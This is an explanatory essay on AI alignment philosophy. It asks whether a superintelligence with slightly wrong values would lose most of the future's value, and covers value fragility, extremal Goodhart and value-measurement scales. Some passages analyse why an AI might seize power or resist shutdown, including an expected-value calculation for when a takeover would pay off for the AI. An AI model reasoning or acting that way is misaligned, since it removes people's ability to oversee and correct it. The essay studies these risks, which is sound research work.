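# Would a nearly aligned superintelligence achieve only a small fraction of the best possible future?

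## What near-alignment means and how the value of a future is measured

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task that matters for shaping the future. AI alignment is the work of giving AI systems the values, or the dispositions to act, that people intend them to have. Most writing about alignment concerns gross failure, where an AI kills people or permanently takes power from them. A smaller literature in AI safety and moral philosophy concerns near-aligned systems, whose values or dispositions come close to the intended ones without matching them. Some writers hold that a small error in a superintelligence's aims would lose nearly everything a good future could have contained. Others think that it would lose little, or that the error need not affect the future at all.

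Suppose that designers try to build a superintelligence that looks after humanity, and almost succeed. It ends disease, poverty and war, and it harms nobody. But it has learned to care only about people on Earth, while its designers meant people anywhere. It therefore never settles other star systems and rejects every proposal to do so. A million years later, ten billion healthy, rich people live on Earth, but civilisation has achieved only a small part of what it could have. Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about how much has been lost. One who thinks that more good lives make a better world would see an enormous loss, while one who thinks that ten billion flourishing people are about as much as anyone could ask for would see hardly any.

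### Closeness, catastrophe and quality

Three questions are easily confused: how close an AI's values are to the intended ones, whether a catastrophe happens, and how good the resulting future is. The first is about the AI. The second is about events and is usually treated as yes-or-no, while the third is a matter of degree. A catastrophe could happen even if the AI has good values, and avoiding one does not guarantee a good future.

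An AI with good values might still take control from humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would still have reason to take over the world, since power would help it reach them. Humans would then lose control, but the future would still be good. An AI with bad values would not necessarily cause a disaster. Even one with quite alien motives might obey its users faithfully, and the future would then be as good or as poor as the users made it.

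An existential catastrophe is also different from human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to ruin its potential drastically and permanently. On that definition, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi note in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. A misaligned superintelligence might cause a catastrophe without extinction by taking control and making a nearly worthless future, while keeping some humans alive much as humans keep giant pandas. Conversely, humans could die out and another species could build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth remains habitable. In *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the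 transition to advanced AI, MacAskill and Philip Trammell think it more likely than not that nonhuman life would do so if *Homo sapiens* alone disappeared.

### What "near-aligned" can mean

On one reading, the near-aligned AI runs the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment, uses the word "sovereign" for an AI whose values match what humans would want on reflection so exactly that they could let it optimise the galaxies without any power to stop it. A near-aligned sovereign has the same power but slightly wrong values. Carlsmith accepts, for the purposes of his essay, the claim known as value fragility, that an AI optimising extremely hard for long-term goals that are not exactly right would produce a world roughly worthless by human standards. He also accepts that if AIs built with current techniques came to have long-term goals of this sort, those goals would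 probably not be exactly right.

But he makes an exception for values that put "non-trivial weight on something exactly right". This gives a different reading of near-alignment, in which the AI holds the right values among others and gives them a small share of its concern. How much that helps depends on what "weight" means. Suppose an AI gives 5% of its concern to the right values and 95% to something worthless but harmless, and that value grows in proportion to the resources used well.

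If an AI gives 5% of its concern to the right values and 95% to something worthless, and divides resources in proportion, the future gets 5% of the value it could have had. If the AI instead maximises a weighted sum, in which a unit of resources adds 0.05 when used well and 0.95 when used for the worthless thing, every unit goes to the worthless thing and the future gets no value. If a tenth of the resources is enough to satisfy the AI's desire for the worthless thing, the other nine-tenths go to the right values, since nothing else competes for them, and the future gets 90%. An AI with 5% concern for the right values could therefore achieve almost any fraction of the possible value, depending on how it combines its goals and whether the competing ones can be satisfied.

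Carlsmith wants alignment research to aim instead for an AI that follows instructions safely, even if its motives are flawed. "Safely" means without going rogue, for example by seizing power or by resisting shutdown or changes to its values. This depends mostly on the AI's motives about its own actions, such as a refusal to take any step that breaks the instructions, and much less on what it would like the universe to contain. Those motives can be strange and still work, just as image classifiers may be reliable enough for real use even though they misread doctored pictures that would fool no human. The AI has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, at the level of ability it actually has, which is a lower standard than being fit to rule. Carlsmith still doesn't think this standard is easy to meet, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives to keep a smarter-than-human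 system from seeking power.

An error in a sovereign AI's values directly affects the future. The same error in an obedient AI may never affect the outcome, because people choose what the AI does. But people's own errors do affect it, so safe obedience doesn't determine how good the future will be.

### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Estimating how much value near-alignment would lose requires a measure of how good a future is. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) assign extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1, then value every other future by comparing it with a gamble between those two. A future is worth 0.4 if it is exactly as good as a 40% chance of a best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction, because the gamble's expected value is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

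We can find the value of a given future by comparing it with gambles that offer different chances of the best feasible future and otherwise end in extinction. Someone who thinks the given future is better than a 30% chance of the best one, but worse than a 50% chance, values it between 0.3 and 0.5. Extinction is worth 0, so futures worse than extinction have negative values. If extinction is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and some dreadful one, the dreadful one is worth −1, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

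Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A violent extinction next year and a gentle one after a million happy years are not equally good, so the zero point has to be one specific event. The natural choice is painless extinction in the near term. MacAskill and Trammell measure value as the difference that Earth-originating life makes to the universe. On that measure, an AI from Earth could score well below 0 without hurting anyone, if it took stars that an alien civilisation would have used well and filled them with junk.

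A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile when all the ways the future could go are ranked from worst to best and weighted by how likely each is. Better futures are conceivable, but there is only a one in ten thousand chance of getting one. MacAskill (2025) explains the choice of odds in *Better Futures*, the collection that reprints the essay with its notes. The odds are those that an observer would assign if they were much better informed than anyone alive but still unable to predict chaotic processes. The value at that percentile stays fixed once set. If it moved with events, an improvement to every possible future would raise the standard equally, and no progress would register.

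The scale works only for a theory of value that meets four conditions about prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. No pair is beyond comparison.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so good or so bad that probabilities cease to matter.
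- Independence: if A is better than B, then a 30% chance of A with C otherwise is better than a 30% chance of B with the same C otherwise. The part that the two gambles share makes no difference.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet conditions of this kind acts as if maximising the expected value of some numerical function. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the theorem to what is impartially better rather than to what one person prefers. As with a temperature scale, only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary, so setting extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1 fixes the value of every other future.

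Some reasonable moral views fail these conditions. A person might hold that a small, wise civilisation and a vast, merry one are not comparable, which violates completeness. MacAskill and Moorhouse call completeness a very substantive assumption, and they mention work by Erik Carlson showing that certain incomplete views still permit measurement with ratios. A person might also hold that even a tiny probability of a single torture is unacceptable, however much extra happiness comes with it, which violates continuity. Others reject the idea of impartial goodness and speak only of what is good for someone. On such views, there may be no exact fraction of the best future that an AI would achieve, though many people who hold them can still judge that one future is much worse than another.

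The conditions do not require the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. The scale measures what to hope for, so one can think a gamble more valuable than a sure thing, and hope that it comes about, while thinking it very wrong to impose that gamble on other people. The scale also does not require objective moral facts. MacAskill suggests that an antirealist can replace the realist's "correct theory" with the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection.

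Any number given for the value of a future depends on a theory of value. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, a future of a hundred billion free and happy people, which they call common-sense utopia, has value 0.0001 on a theory with no upper limit to value and 0.8 on theories with an upper limit. The figures are invented, but much of the debate over near-aligned AI is about the gap they illustrate.

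### Where catastrophe falls on the scale

On a graded scale, an existential catastrophe is a range of values near the bottom. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as near 0 if its value is within 0.001 of 0. They need a threshold because, from many moral perspectives, a future in which a misaligned AI takes over is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* similarly counts anything that soon locks in a future of nearly no value as a failure to survive, including a takeover by a valueless superintelligence that leaves humans alive.

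If a superintelligence with slightly wrong values took permanent control and created a future worth 0.3, most people would call it a catastrophe, and MacAskill elsewhere lists permanent disempowerment among the catastrophes to avoid. But that future is worth three hundred times the 0.001 threshold, so by that measure it isn't one. Someone who gives a probability of "AI catastrophe" should therefore state whether they mean loss of control or loss of value, since for near-aligned systems the two may give different answers more often than not.

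MacAskill and Assadi quote Bostrom's remark that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when many plausible scenarios fall along a continuum between the two.

A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

| Value | Equally good gamble | Name |
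|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certainty of a best feasible future | Best feasible future |
| 0.9 or more | At least a 90% chance of the best, otherwise extinction | Near-best future (eutopia) |
| 0.5 or more | At least a 50% chance of the best, otherwise extinction | Mostly-great future |
| 0.01 | A 1% chance of the best, otherwise extinction | None; above the catastrophe line |
| Within 0.001 of 0 | At most a 0.1% chance of the best, where the value is positive | Existential catastrophe, on MacAskill and Trammell's threshold |
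| 0 | Certainty of extinction | Extinction |

The 0.5 mark has no special significance, because the scale is defined so that moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as moving from 0.45 to 0.55. The thresholds are a convenient way to ask what share of possible futures comes near the top of the scale.

### Fussy and easygoing theories

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory of value easygoing if many different futures rank near the top under it, and fussy if very few do. Their test is the probability of a future that is mostly great according to the theory, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. If that probability is very low, say under 1%, the theory is fussy. The higher it is, the more easygoing the theory.

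The assumption about effort concerns only one motive, the wish to bring about what is best, whatever that turns out to be. It holds that nobody in the imagined futures pursues this more seriously than people do now. People still pursue health, money, love, status and their various causes, and these pursuits may lead to an excellent future.

So whether a theory is easygoing or fussy depends partly on how we expect the future to go. For example, a theory might hold that all that matters is that people live as they choose. This theory is easygoing if surviving civilisations tend to become rich and free, but it may be fussy if they tend to end up under harsh rule. Two people who accept it can disagree about which label it deserves because they expect different futures.

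A fussy theory also leaves the question about AI partly open. The test describes futures in which nobody is aiming at the best outcome, whereas a near-aligned sovereign aims, with enormous power, at something close to it. The sovereign might therefore achieve a highly valuable future that history would almost never reach by accident, depending on how steeply value falls with small departures from the best outcome. An easygoing theory doesn't settle the question either. It gives high value to the futures that ordinary human effort makes likely, but a superintelligence pushing hard on slightly wrong values could produce a future that ordinary effort would almost never reach, and the theory may give that future much less value.

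### How a wonderful future can be worth 0.01

A future can score low on this scale even if everyone in it has a good life. Suppose the best feasible future contains a hundred times as many people as a smaller one, with equally good lives. On a theory where value is proportional to the number of good lives, the smaller future is worth 0.01, even though its inhabitants might find nothing wrong with their society. The smaller future might also be far better than the present. MacAskill suggests that the gap between today's world and common-sense utopia could be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

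The number is hard to accept because of the gamble it implies. If a wonderful future is worth 0.01, then a 2% chance of a best feasible future and a 98% chance of extinction is twice as good as having that wonderful future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge the oddity that, if their conclusion is right, one should hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction rather than the certainty of many futures that would be truly wonderful in absolute terms.

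MacAskill and Assadi report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, it would not be worth giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of any future, however good, with painless extinction otherwise. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1, this implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.001, so it could still be worth just 0.01. Someone who thinks common-sense utopia is mostly great must also think it at least as good as a 50% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. Many people would readily accept this stronger claim, which is the one that conflicts with a fussy theory.

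The value of a future also differs from the quantity of good things in it. Because the scale is based on gambles, it already includes any view about how much risk is worth taking for more. A person could agree that the best feasible future would contain a hundred times as much happiness as a smaller one and still value the smaller one at 0.8, if they think most of what matters is secure once some billions of people are flourishing. Someone who values it at 0.01 is therefore making a claim about how much the additional happiness matters, as well as about how large the universe is.

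## The case that slightly wrong values lose almost everything

In 2009 Yudkowsky gave what is still the best-known argument that the future would be nearly worthless if an AI with slightly wrong values ran it and nobody could check its power. He claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something steers it with goals inherited, reliably and in detail, from human morals and from the standards people use to revise their morals. The claim isn't only about AI, since a government or humanity as a whole could also do the steering.

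### Removing one value at a time

To show how accurate an AI's values must be, Yudkowsky imagines powerful minds that each pursue nearly everything humans value, with one component missing. A mind that lacked only the human dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time in every galaxy it could reach. Another might value the feelings that people most enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without doing any of these things. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible.

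His conclusion is narrower than many summaries of it. He says that human value has more than one component whose loss alone would reduce the value of the future to nothing, but he adds that "Not every single blow will shatter all value". He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the components that matter most, and he thinks humans might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these.

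But he sometimes makes a stronger claim. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if we had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value created by an AI that followed the mutated version would fall off rapidly. Mutations are small arbitrary changes that need not remove any whole component. The examples about boredom, reality and consciousness each leave out something large, so they give little support to this claim.

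Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not restore a missing value by noticing the mistake, because a mind judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. A mind that cares nothing for variety has no reason to start caring. Nor can we count on the value returning because it is useful. Any efficient agent has to explore, for example, which looks rather like boredom. But exploring is useful only while it is likely to turn up something better, whereas bored humans want novelty for its own sake. An agent with a billion years ahead of it might spend the first million trying alternatives and the remaining 99.9% of the time repeating the best one.

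The wiki entry *complexity of value* makes the same point about freedom. A powerful AI that maximised happiness need not protect freedom, even though people usually need some freedom to be happy. It would look for whatever produces the most happiness, which would be a large number of brains kept permanently at their happiest. One good thing may lead to another in ordinary life without being the best way a superintelligence could find to produce it.

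Some people find this argument parochial, since a civilisation quite unlike ours might be full of beings who find great worth in their own goals. Yudkowsky says he would welcome strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thinks the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and that an AI without it would have no reason to create one.

It is harder to tell whether the futures in his examples are worth nothing. Carlsmith has friends who endorse repeating the best experience forever, or living in machines that supply perfect experiences without contact with reality. Someone who thinks that only felt happiness matters might put a universe of endlessly repeated bliss close to 1 on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines, but he would still give up a lot to have them rather than a universe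 of paperclips, the traditional example of a worthless product in discussions of AI. Losing one component destroys everything only if the other components are worth almost nothing without it. That may well be true of consciousness, but it is much more disputable for variety and contact with reality.

### Which premises the pessimistic conclusion needs

Carlsmith defines value fragility more generally, as the claim that when two agents have slightly different values, a future optimised very hard for one agent's values will by default be worth little by the other's. Here an agent's values are those it would hold after thinking them through and resolving the conflicts among them. He also offers a version that leaves out this reflection and just compares two sets of values. Neither version implies anything about what AIs will be like, so a pessimist about near-aligned AI needs other premises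 too.

| Claim | Content | Does the pessimistic conclusion need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Value fragility | Hard optimisation for slightly different values produces a future worth little by one's own | Yes |
| Non-convergent reflection | Minds that start out slightly different reach somewhat different values on reflection | Only if the AI reflects before it acts, so that reflection could correct its errors |
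| Optimisation for reflective values | Sophisticated agents end up pursuing roughly what they would endorse on reflection | No |
| Extreme optimisation | Sophisticated agents with mature technology pursue their goals to extremes | Yes, where the error is small |

Fragility and non-convergence are independent. Many different minds might reach the same values after enough thought, even if any slight difference that remained would be disastrous. Or their values might always remain slightly different without much harm. Carlsmith guesses that small variations on a single person would often arrive at the same values. The pessimist's argument also doesn't require the AI to pursue what it would endorse on reflection. If an AI fills the universe with paperclips when more thought would have led it to prefer staples, it has made a mistake by its own standards, but the result is no better for anyone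 else.

Fragility also doesn't hold for every pair of values. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist will be fully satisfied by an agent that wants as many as possible. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might not object much to a universe of paperclips or rocks, where nobody suffers. And an agent whose desires are easy to satisfy may leave room for another's values, if it gives them any weight.

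The premise about extreme optimisation is less obvious than it looks. The usual picture of a paperclip maximiser assumes that the AI has a single goal, cares equally about all times and places, and always wants more. A superintelligence could instead have many goals, some of which might be rules about its own conduct. It might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%. Such an AI could still take the galaxies if that were easy enough, so limited desires don't guarantee safety. But a very capable agent need not push everything to its limit just because it has preferences.

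### Why a good approximation might fail at the extremes

The main theoretical reason to believe in fragility is called extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. In the AI version, the slightly wrong values agree well enough with the right ones over a limited range of familiar cases. But a superintelligence searches a far larger space, including arrangements of matter that no human has considered, and there the agreement breaks down.

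Suppose an AI accurately rates how good futures are, except that it greatly overrates one in a million. An AI that chose among a hundred futures would have only about a 0.01% chance of coming across an overrated one. An AI that searched a trillion would find about a million of them and would probably choose one, since they would have the highest scores. The ratings are equally accurate in both cases, but the more powerful AI does worse because it considers more options.

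In its strongest form, the argument adds that beyond the familiar range, how highly the AI scores a future is unrelated to that future's true value. The future the AI likes best should then be about as good, on average, as a random arrangement of matter and energy, which most people would consider worthless.

Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that values have to be exactly right, and he says the argument's supporters need to explain much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. It is unclear how often slightly wrong values greatly overrate a future, and by how much. It is also unclear how bad the overrated futures are. An AI with a distorted idea of happiness might create billions of people who are fairly happy, though less happy than it believes, or it might create things that feel nothing at all. Neither future is a random arrangement of matter, because the AI is still aiming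 at something related to happiness. Even a weak connection with what matters could raise a future's value from 0 to 0.3 of the best possible.

We can rule out disaster if, for example, the AI rates every feasible future within 0.05 of its true value on a scale from 0 to 1. The best feasible future is worth 1, so the AI rates it at least 0.95. Any future the AI prefers to that one must also be rated at least 0.95, so its true value is at least 0.90. The AI therefore produces a near-best future, however hard it optimises.

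So an AI whose values are wrong by only a small amount about every future is not dangerous. To lose almost everything, it must be badly wrong about at least some futures. Its values might still count as close to the right ones in another sense, because the two sets of values agree on every case people have tested or have nearly identical descriptions. Yudkowsky's mutated specification is close in its description, like a phone number with one wrong digit, which still reaches a stranger. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on which kind of closeness AI training produces, and formal results about proxy goals can settle this only for the kinds of error they assume.

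### Missing a nose

The researcher Katja Grace has objected that the standard examples involve very particular ways for values to be slightly different. In these examples, as Carlsmith notes, an entire value such as boredom is lost. Grace compares this with calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But systems that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Someone listing everything that makes life good might well forget consciousness, but a system that learned from a vast number of examples would probably make less drastic errors.

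The obvious reply is that generating a face is different from optimising for one. A face generator produces typical faces, while a sovereign AI would look for the future that best fits its idea of a good one. When researchers search without constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and strange patterns that no person would recognise. A system could therefore understand ordinary good lives very well but be badly wrong about the best possible one. But these networks learned from limited data, and an AI with richer experience of the world might have concepts much closer to human ones. It might also keep learning as it became more capable, instead of relying on concepts fixed early on.

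Carlsmith has a similar worry about the paperclip example. Human values and paperclips have almost nothing in common, so even a mild effort to make paperclips produces very little that humans want. This makes any error look fatal, but the AI in the example isn't nearly aligned. AI developers commonly train systems to be helpful, harmless and honest. An AI that learned slightly distorted versions of those ideas might act almost exactly as its designers intended across a wide range of situations. Its behaviour might become radically different only at a much greater level of power or in very unusual circumstances, and nobody has worked out where that point is. In near-aligned cases, a small difference matters much only under extreme optimisation, which is why the premise about extreme optimisation is so important here.

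Grace also suggests that even if an AI with somewhat wrong values took permanent control, people today might regard the result as a wondrous utopia, though not as good as the best one they could design after thousands of years of thought. A pessimist could accept this claim about how the future would look to us, because on a theory where value grows in proportion to resources, a wondrous utopia on a few planets could still have much less than 1% of the value of the best possible future. Some of the disagreement about fragility may therefore be about how to measure the loss, which further evidence about AI wouldn't resolve.

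### Humans with unlimited power

The Goodhart argument applies however small the difference in values is. Carlsmith points out that it should then also apply between humans, since no two people have exactly the same values. If a small error in an AI's values would make its ideal future worthless to us, a small difference between two people's values could make each one's ideal future worthless to the other.

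Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think in similar ways and belong to some of the same online communities. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians could also disagree about exactly which pleasure is best, and each might regard the others' preferred universe as a waste.

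The writer Scott Alexander compares moral systems to train lines around San Francisco that share a track for many stops and then separate. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. If they follow their principles far enough, Alexander jokes, the utilitarians will cover the universe with rats on heroin and the believers will spend all their time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. People's agreement on everyday moral questions is therefore weak evidence that they would agree about how to use a galaxy.

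Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, each give a reason to think that AIs will develop the wrong goals. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a tangle of makeshift parts, whose eventual goals depend sensitively on how they resolve their inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that someone with a false belief will sooner or later make a prediction that fails, whereas nothing in the world corrects an agent with the wrong goals. Carlsmith replies that human minds are also a tangle of makeshift parts, and that nothing in the world corrects human goals either.

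Humans have similar bodies and genes and share much of their culture, while an AI starts out much less like any of us. But Carlsmith notes that nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to avoid the problem. Perhaps people would converge on the same values after reflection, though he calls this a convenient assumption that still lacks a defence. Or perhaps people's selfish wishes are easy to satisfy, which would leave most of the universe for shared goals. In that case, AI developers might be able to give AIs wishes that are equally easy to satisfy.

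If none of these responses works, people should not trust anyone but themselves with the future. They shouldn't even trust their later selves, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and says it isn't Yudkowsky's view. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans, if they controlled everything, would create a future much better than one full of paperclips. Anyone who agrees must accept that some differences in values are fairly harmless, even with extreme optimisation. They can still argue that an AI's differences would be worse, but they have to explain why, not just point out that the differences exist.

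### Several AIs with different wrong values

Human societies get by without identical values partly because nobody has the power to impose theirs on everyone else, so a world with many AIs might be safer than one with a single ruler. Carlsmith accepts that the balance of power matters a great deal but doubts that dividing power among AIs would solve the problem. If one AI wants staples, another thumbtacks and a third paperclips, they may trade peacefully and fill the universe with all three. This might be only slightly better than paperclips alone.

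Having many AIs increases the chance that at least one has the right values. Suppose that each AI has an independent 1% chance of this, and that all other values lead to worthless but harmless results. If value is proportional to resources, a single ruling AI would give the future an expected value of 0.01. A hundred AIs with equal shares would give the same expected value, since each controls a hundredth of the resources and has a 1% chance of using them well. However, the chance that at least one uses its share well is 63%. If 1% of the universe's resources were instead enough for a future worth 0.8, the hundred AIs would give an expected value of about 0.5, while a single ruling AI would still give 0.01.

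The benefit of having many AIs depends on how much good a small share of resources can do. It also depends on the AIs having independent errors, which is unlikely if developers train them in similar ways, and on the others not interfering with one that has the right values. If the chance that any one AI gets the values exactly right is one in a billion rather than 1%, having a hundred AIs makes no practical difference. Carlsmith would like a better account of how competition or cooperation among AIs could produce something good when none of them has the right values, but he hasn't found a convincing one.

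A reader's reply to Carlsmith's essay argues that pessimism about many AIs goes too far. If adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, population growth would be bad for each of us too, because every new person has slightly different values and reduces our share of power. Yet few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This is a good objection to the idea that every additional agent with different values is a threat, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence. New people need to work and trade with the rest of us, whereas Yudkowsky expects AIs to be so much more powerful that humans would have almost nothing to offer them. The reader grants that we shouldn't be surprised to be treated badly if all the powerful agents were indifferent to us.

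### What a human future would be worth to the AI

If fragility holds in both directions, a future that humans optimised for their own values would be worth little to an AI whose values were slightly different. This could affect whether the AI tries to take control.

Suppose that, by the AI's standards, a successful takeover is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. If it values a human-run future at 0.9, it gains from an attempt only if the chance of success is above 90%. If fragility makes a human-run future worth just 0.01 to it, any chance above 1% is enough. If the AI has other reasons to hold back, such as an aversion to deceiving or harming people, the threshold would be higher.

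Fragility matters much less if a takeover is easy. An AI that is certain to succeed and has no objection to the methods would gain from taking over even if a human-run future were already worth 0.99 to it. Carlsmith therefore thinks that the classic argument for expecting a takeover, which assumes that a superintelligence could manage it easily and in many ways, doesn't depend on fragility. If a takeover would be difficult, people can reduce the danger without perfecting the AI's values if they credibly promise it a share of the future that it would consider worth having. This would work best with an AI that needs only a small amount of resources to get most of what it wants.

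## The case that the best futures are a narrow target

The fragility argument assumes an agent that pushes hard towards slightly wrong goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion without that assumption. They argue that very few of the futures open to a surviving humanity come close to the best one, whoever is in charge, a view they call "no easy eutopia". If they are right, a nearly aligned AI has little room for error, and neither does any government, company or electorate that shapes the future without knowing exactly what would be best.

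Part of the case is a list of mistakes that a rich and free society could still make. The rest concerns the structure of theories of value and doesn't depend on any particular mistake.

### Moral errors that a society does not notice

Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, kept women in subjection, punished cruelly or fixed people's rank at birth. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these arrangements came from prevailing moral beliefs and were not forced by poverty, and that often even the victims did not find them obviously wrong. They think a moral catastrophe is happening today too. They take the term from the philosopher Evan Williams and use it for any very large loss of value, whether or not many people are to blame. Farming alone makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year, which may cancel out most or all of the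 gains in human wellbeing.

People with very different moral views agree that something has gone badly wrong, but disagree about what. An opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. A cosmopolitan, who gives everyone equal weight regardless of nationality, sees millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. Many religious believers see a world in which most people follow the wrong faith or none. Each of them only has to think that the world has lost a significant part of the value it could have had, not that it is worse than extinction or getting worse.

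This is good evidence that a society can be badly wrong without knowing it, but it is weaker evidence about the future. Most slaves would have chosen other lives if they had been rich and free to choose, so wealth and freedom might remove such wrongs without anyone aiming at the best outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this possibility to a person whose life is good except for chronic pain. That life is far from ideal, but a single new treatment would bring it close. The argument therefore has to rest on errors that would persist even when people have almost everything they want.

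### Errors that could survive abundance

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe ways in which their common-sense utopia could still lose most of its potential. They are replying to a view they call "easygoing liberalism", which holds that a future is about as good as it can be if people can live as they wish. On that view, the common-sense utopia is at least mostly great.

One is population size. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse. Suppose the same resources could support either 100 billion lives with a wellbeing of 100 each or 100 trillion lives with a wellbeing of 5 each, and the critical level is 10. These invented figures give the following results.

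| Use of the resources | Total view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion lives at 100 | 10 trillion | 9 trillion |
| 100 trillion lives at 5 | 500 trillion | −500 trillion |
| Half the resources for each | 255 trillion | −245.5 trillion |

On the total view, the smaller and happier population achieves only 0.02 of what was possible. On the critical-level view, the larger population is far worse than having nobody at all. Splitting the resources isn't a safe compromise, because it is just over half as good as the best option on the total view and a disaster on the critical-level view. People in either population might not notice a mistake, because they are all glad to be alive and adding people does not make the existing ones better off. The length of lives raises the same difficulty, since a future full of happy minds that each exist only briefly could have negative value on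 a critical-level view.

Another possible error is mistreating digital beings, meaning minds that run on computers and matter morally. They may vastly outnumber biological people. If there were a thousand of them for each human, a mistake about how to treat them would affect 99.9% of all lives. Their owners might treat them as ordinary software, which could leave them much worse off than they might have been, even if they did not suffer. Owning them might also be wrong in itself, even if they enjoyed their work. If switching off such a mind kills it, and death is bad in itself, switching them off could do harm on an enormous scale.

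Giving digital minds full rights, including the vote, is not obviously safe either. Digital populations can grow much faster than human ones and would soon hold most of the votes. If human values are distinctively important, almost everything worthwhile might then be lost. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people could make these errors without being confused about ethics. They might know what they owe to digital minds and not care, or take convenient advice from AI systems biased by their training.

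The most general error would be to act on the wrong account of wellbeing. Hedonists think that how well a life goes depends only on how it feels. Others think that it also depends on things such as knowledge and friendship, or that it consists in getting what one wants. These accounts have similar implications for most practical decisions today, since money, health and education usually help people on all of them. But an advanced civilisation could design "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. Creating them would waste resources if autonomy and growth are essential to a good life, but if only experience matters, it would be wasteful to support a civilisation of artists, scientists and friends instead.

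Moorhouse and MacAskill compare rival accounts of value to curves that pass through the same few points and then go off in different directions. People adopted these accounts partly because they fit ordinary cases, so we can't use those cases to decide which one to follow when they diverge. Humans face this problem as much as an AI that learns its values from their judgements.

Future people might also divide up other star systems badly, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or fill the universe with identical excellent lives when variety matters. They might tolerate some suffering for the sake of freedom when suffering should count much more heavily. They might make mistakes about infinite value, or fix their values permanently before thinking them through. Too much fear of error could also do great harm if it made society overbearing.

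Some of these mistakes would be enormous even if they looked modest. Suppose that decision-makers in 2100 care 2% less about each successive year. They could approve a policy that makes the next year better by one unit and every year from 2300 onwards worse by half a unit, because they would count the later losses as only about 0.44 units in total, even if the losses continued for a million years. Someone who cares equally about all years would count them as almost 500,000 units.

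For each question on the list, there is a serious theory on which one answer loses most of the value. That isn't enough to show that the target is narrow, because the true theory might not be so demanding about every question. For example, if human lives and happiness machines are about equally valuable, choosing between them matters little. Suppose that there are ten such questions, and that each has an independent 10% chance of being both crucial and answered wrongly. Humanity would then have a 35% chance of avoiding all of these errors. With 44 such questions, the chance would fall below 1%. How narrow the target is therefore depends heavily on how many questions there are and how much value each mistake loses.

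### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. They suppose that the value of the future is the product of several separate factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future full of happy, free clones would score low on diversity, which would drag down its total value however good everything else was. In one example, the six scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

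They then suppose that each factor's score is random, equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and independent of the others. With five factors, the average score per factor is still 0.5, but the average value of the future is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.031. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of about 0.034, barely above the average, because a few excellent futures pull the average up.

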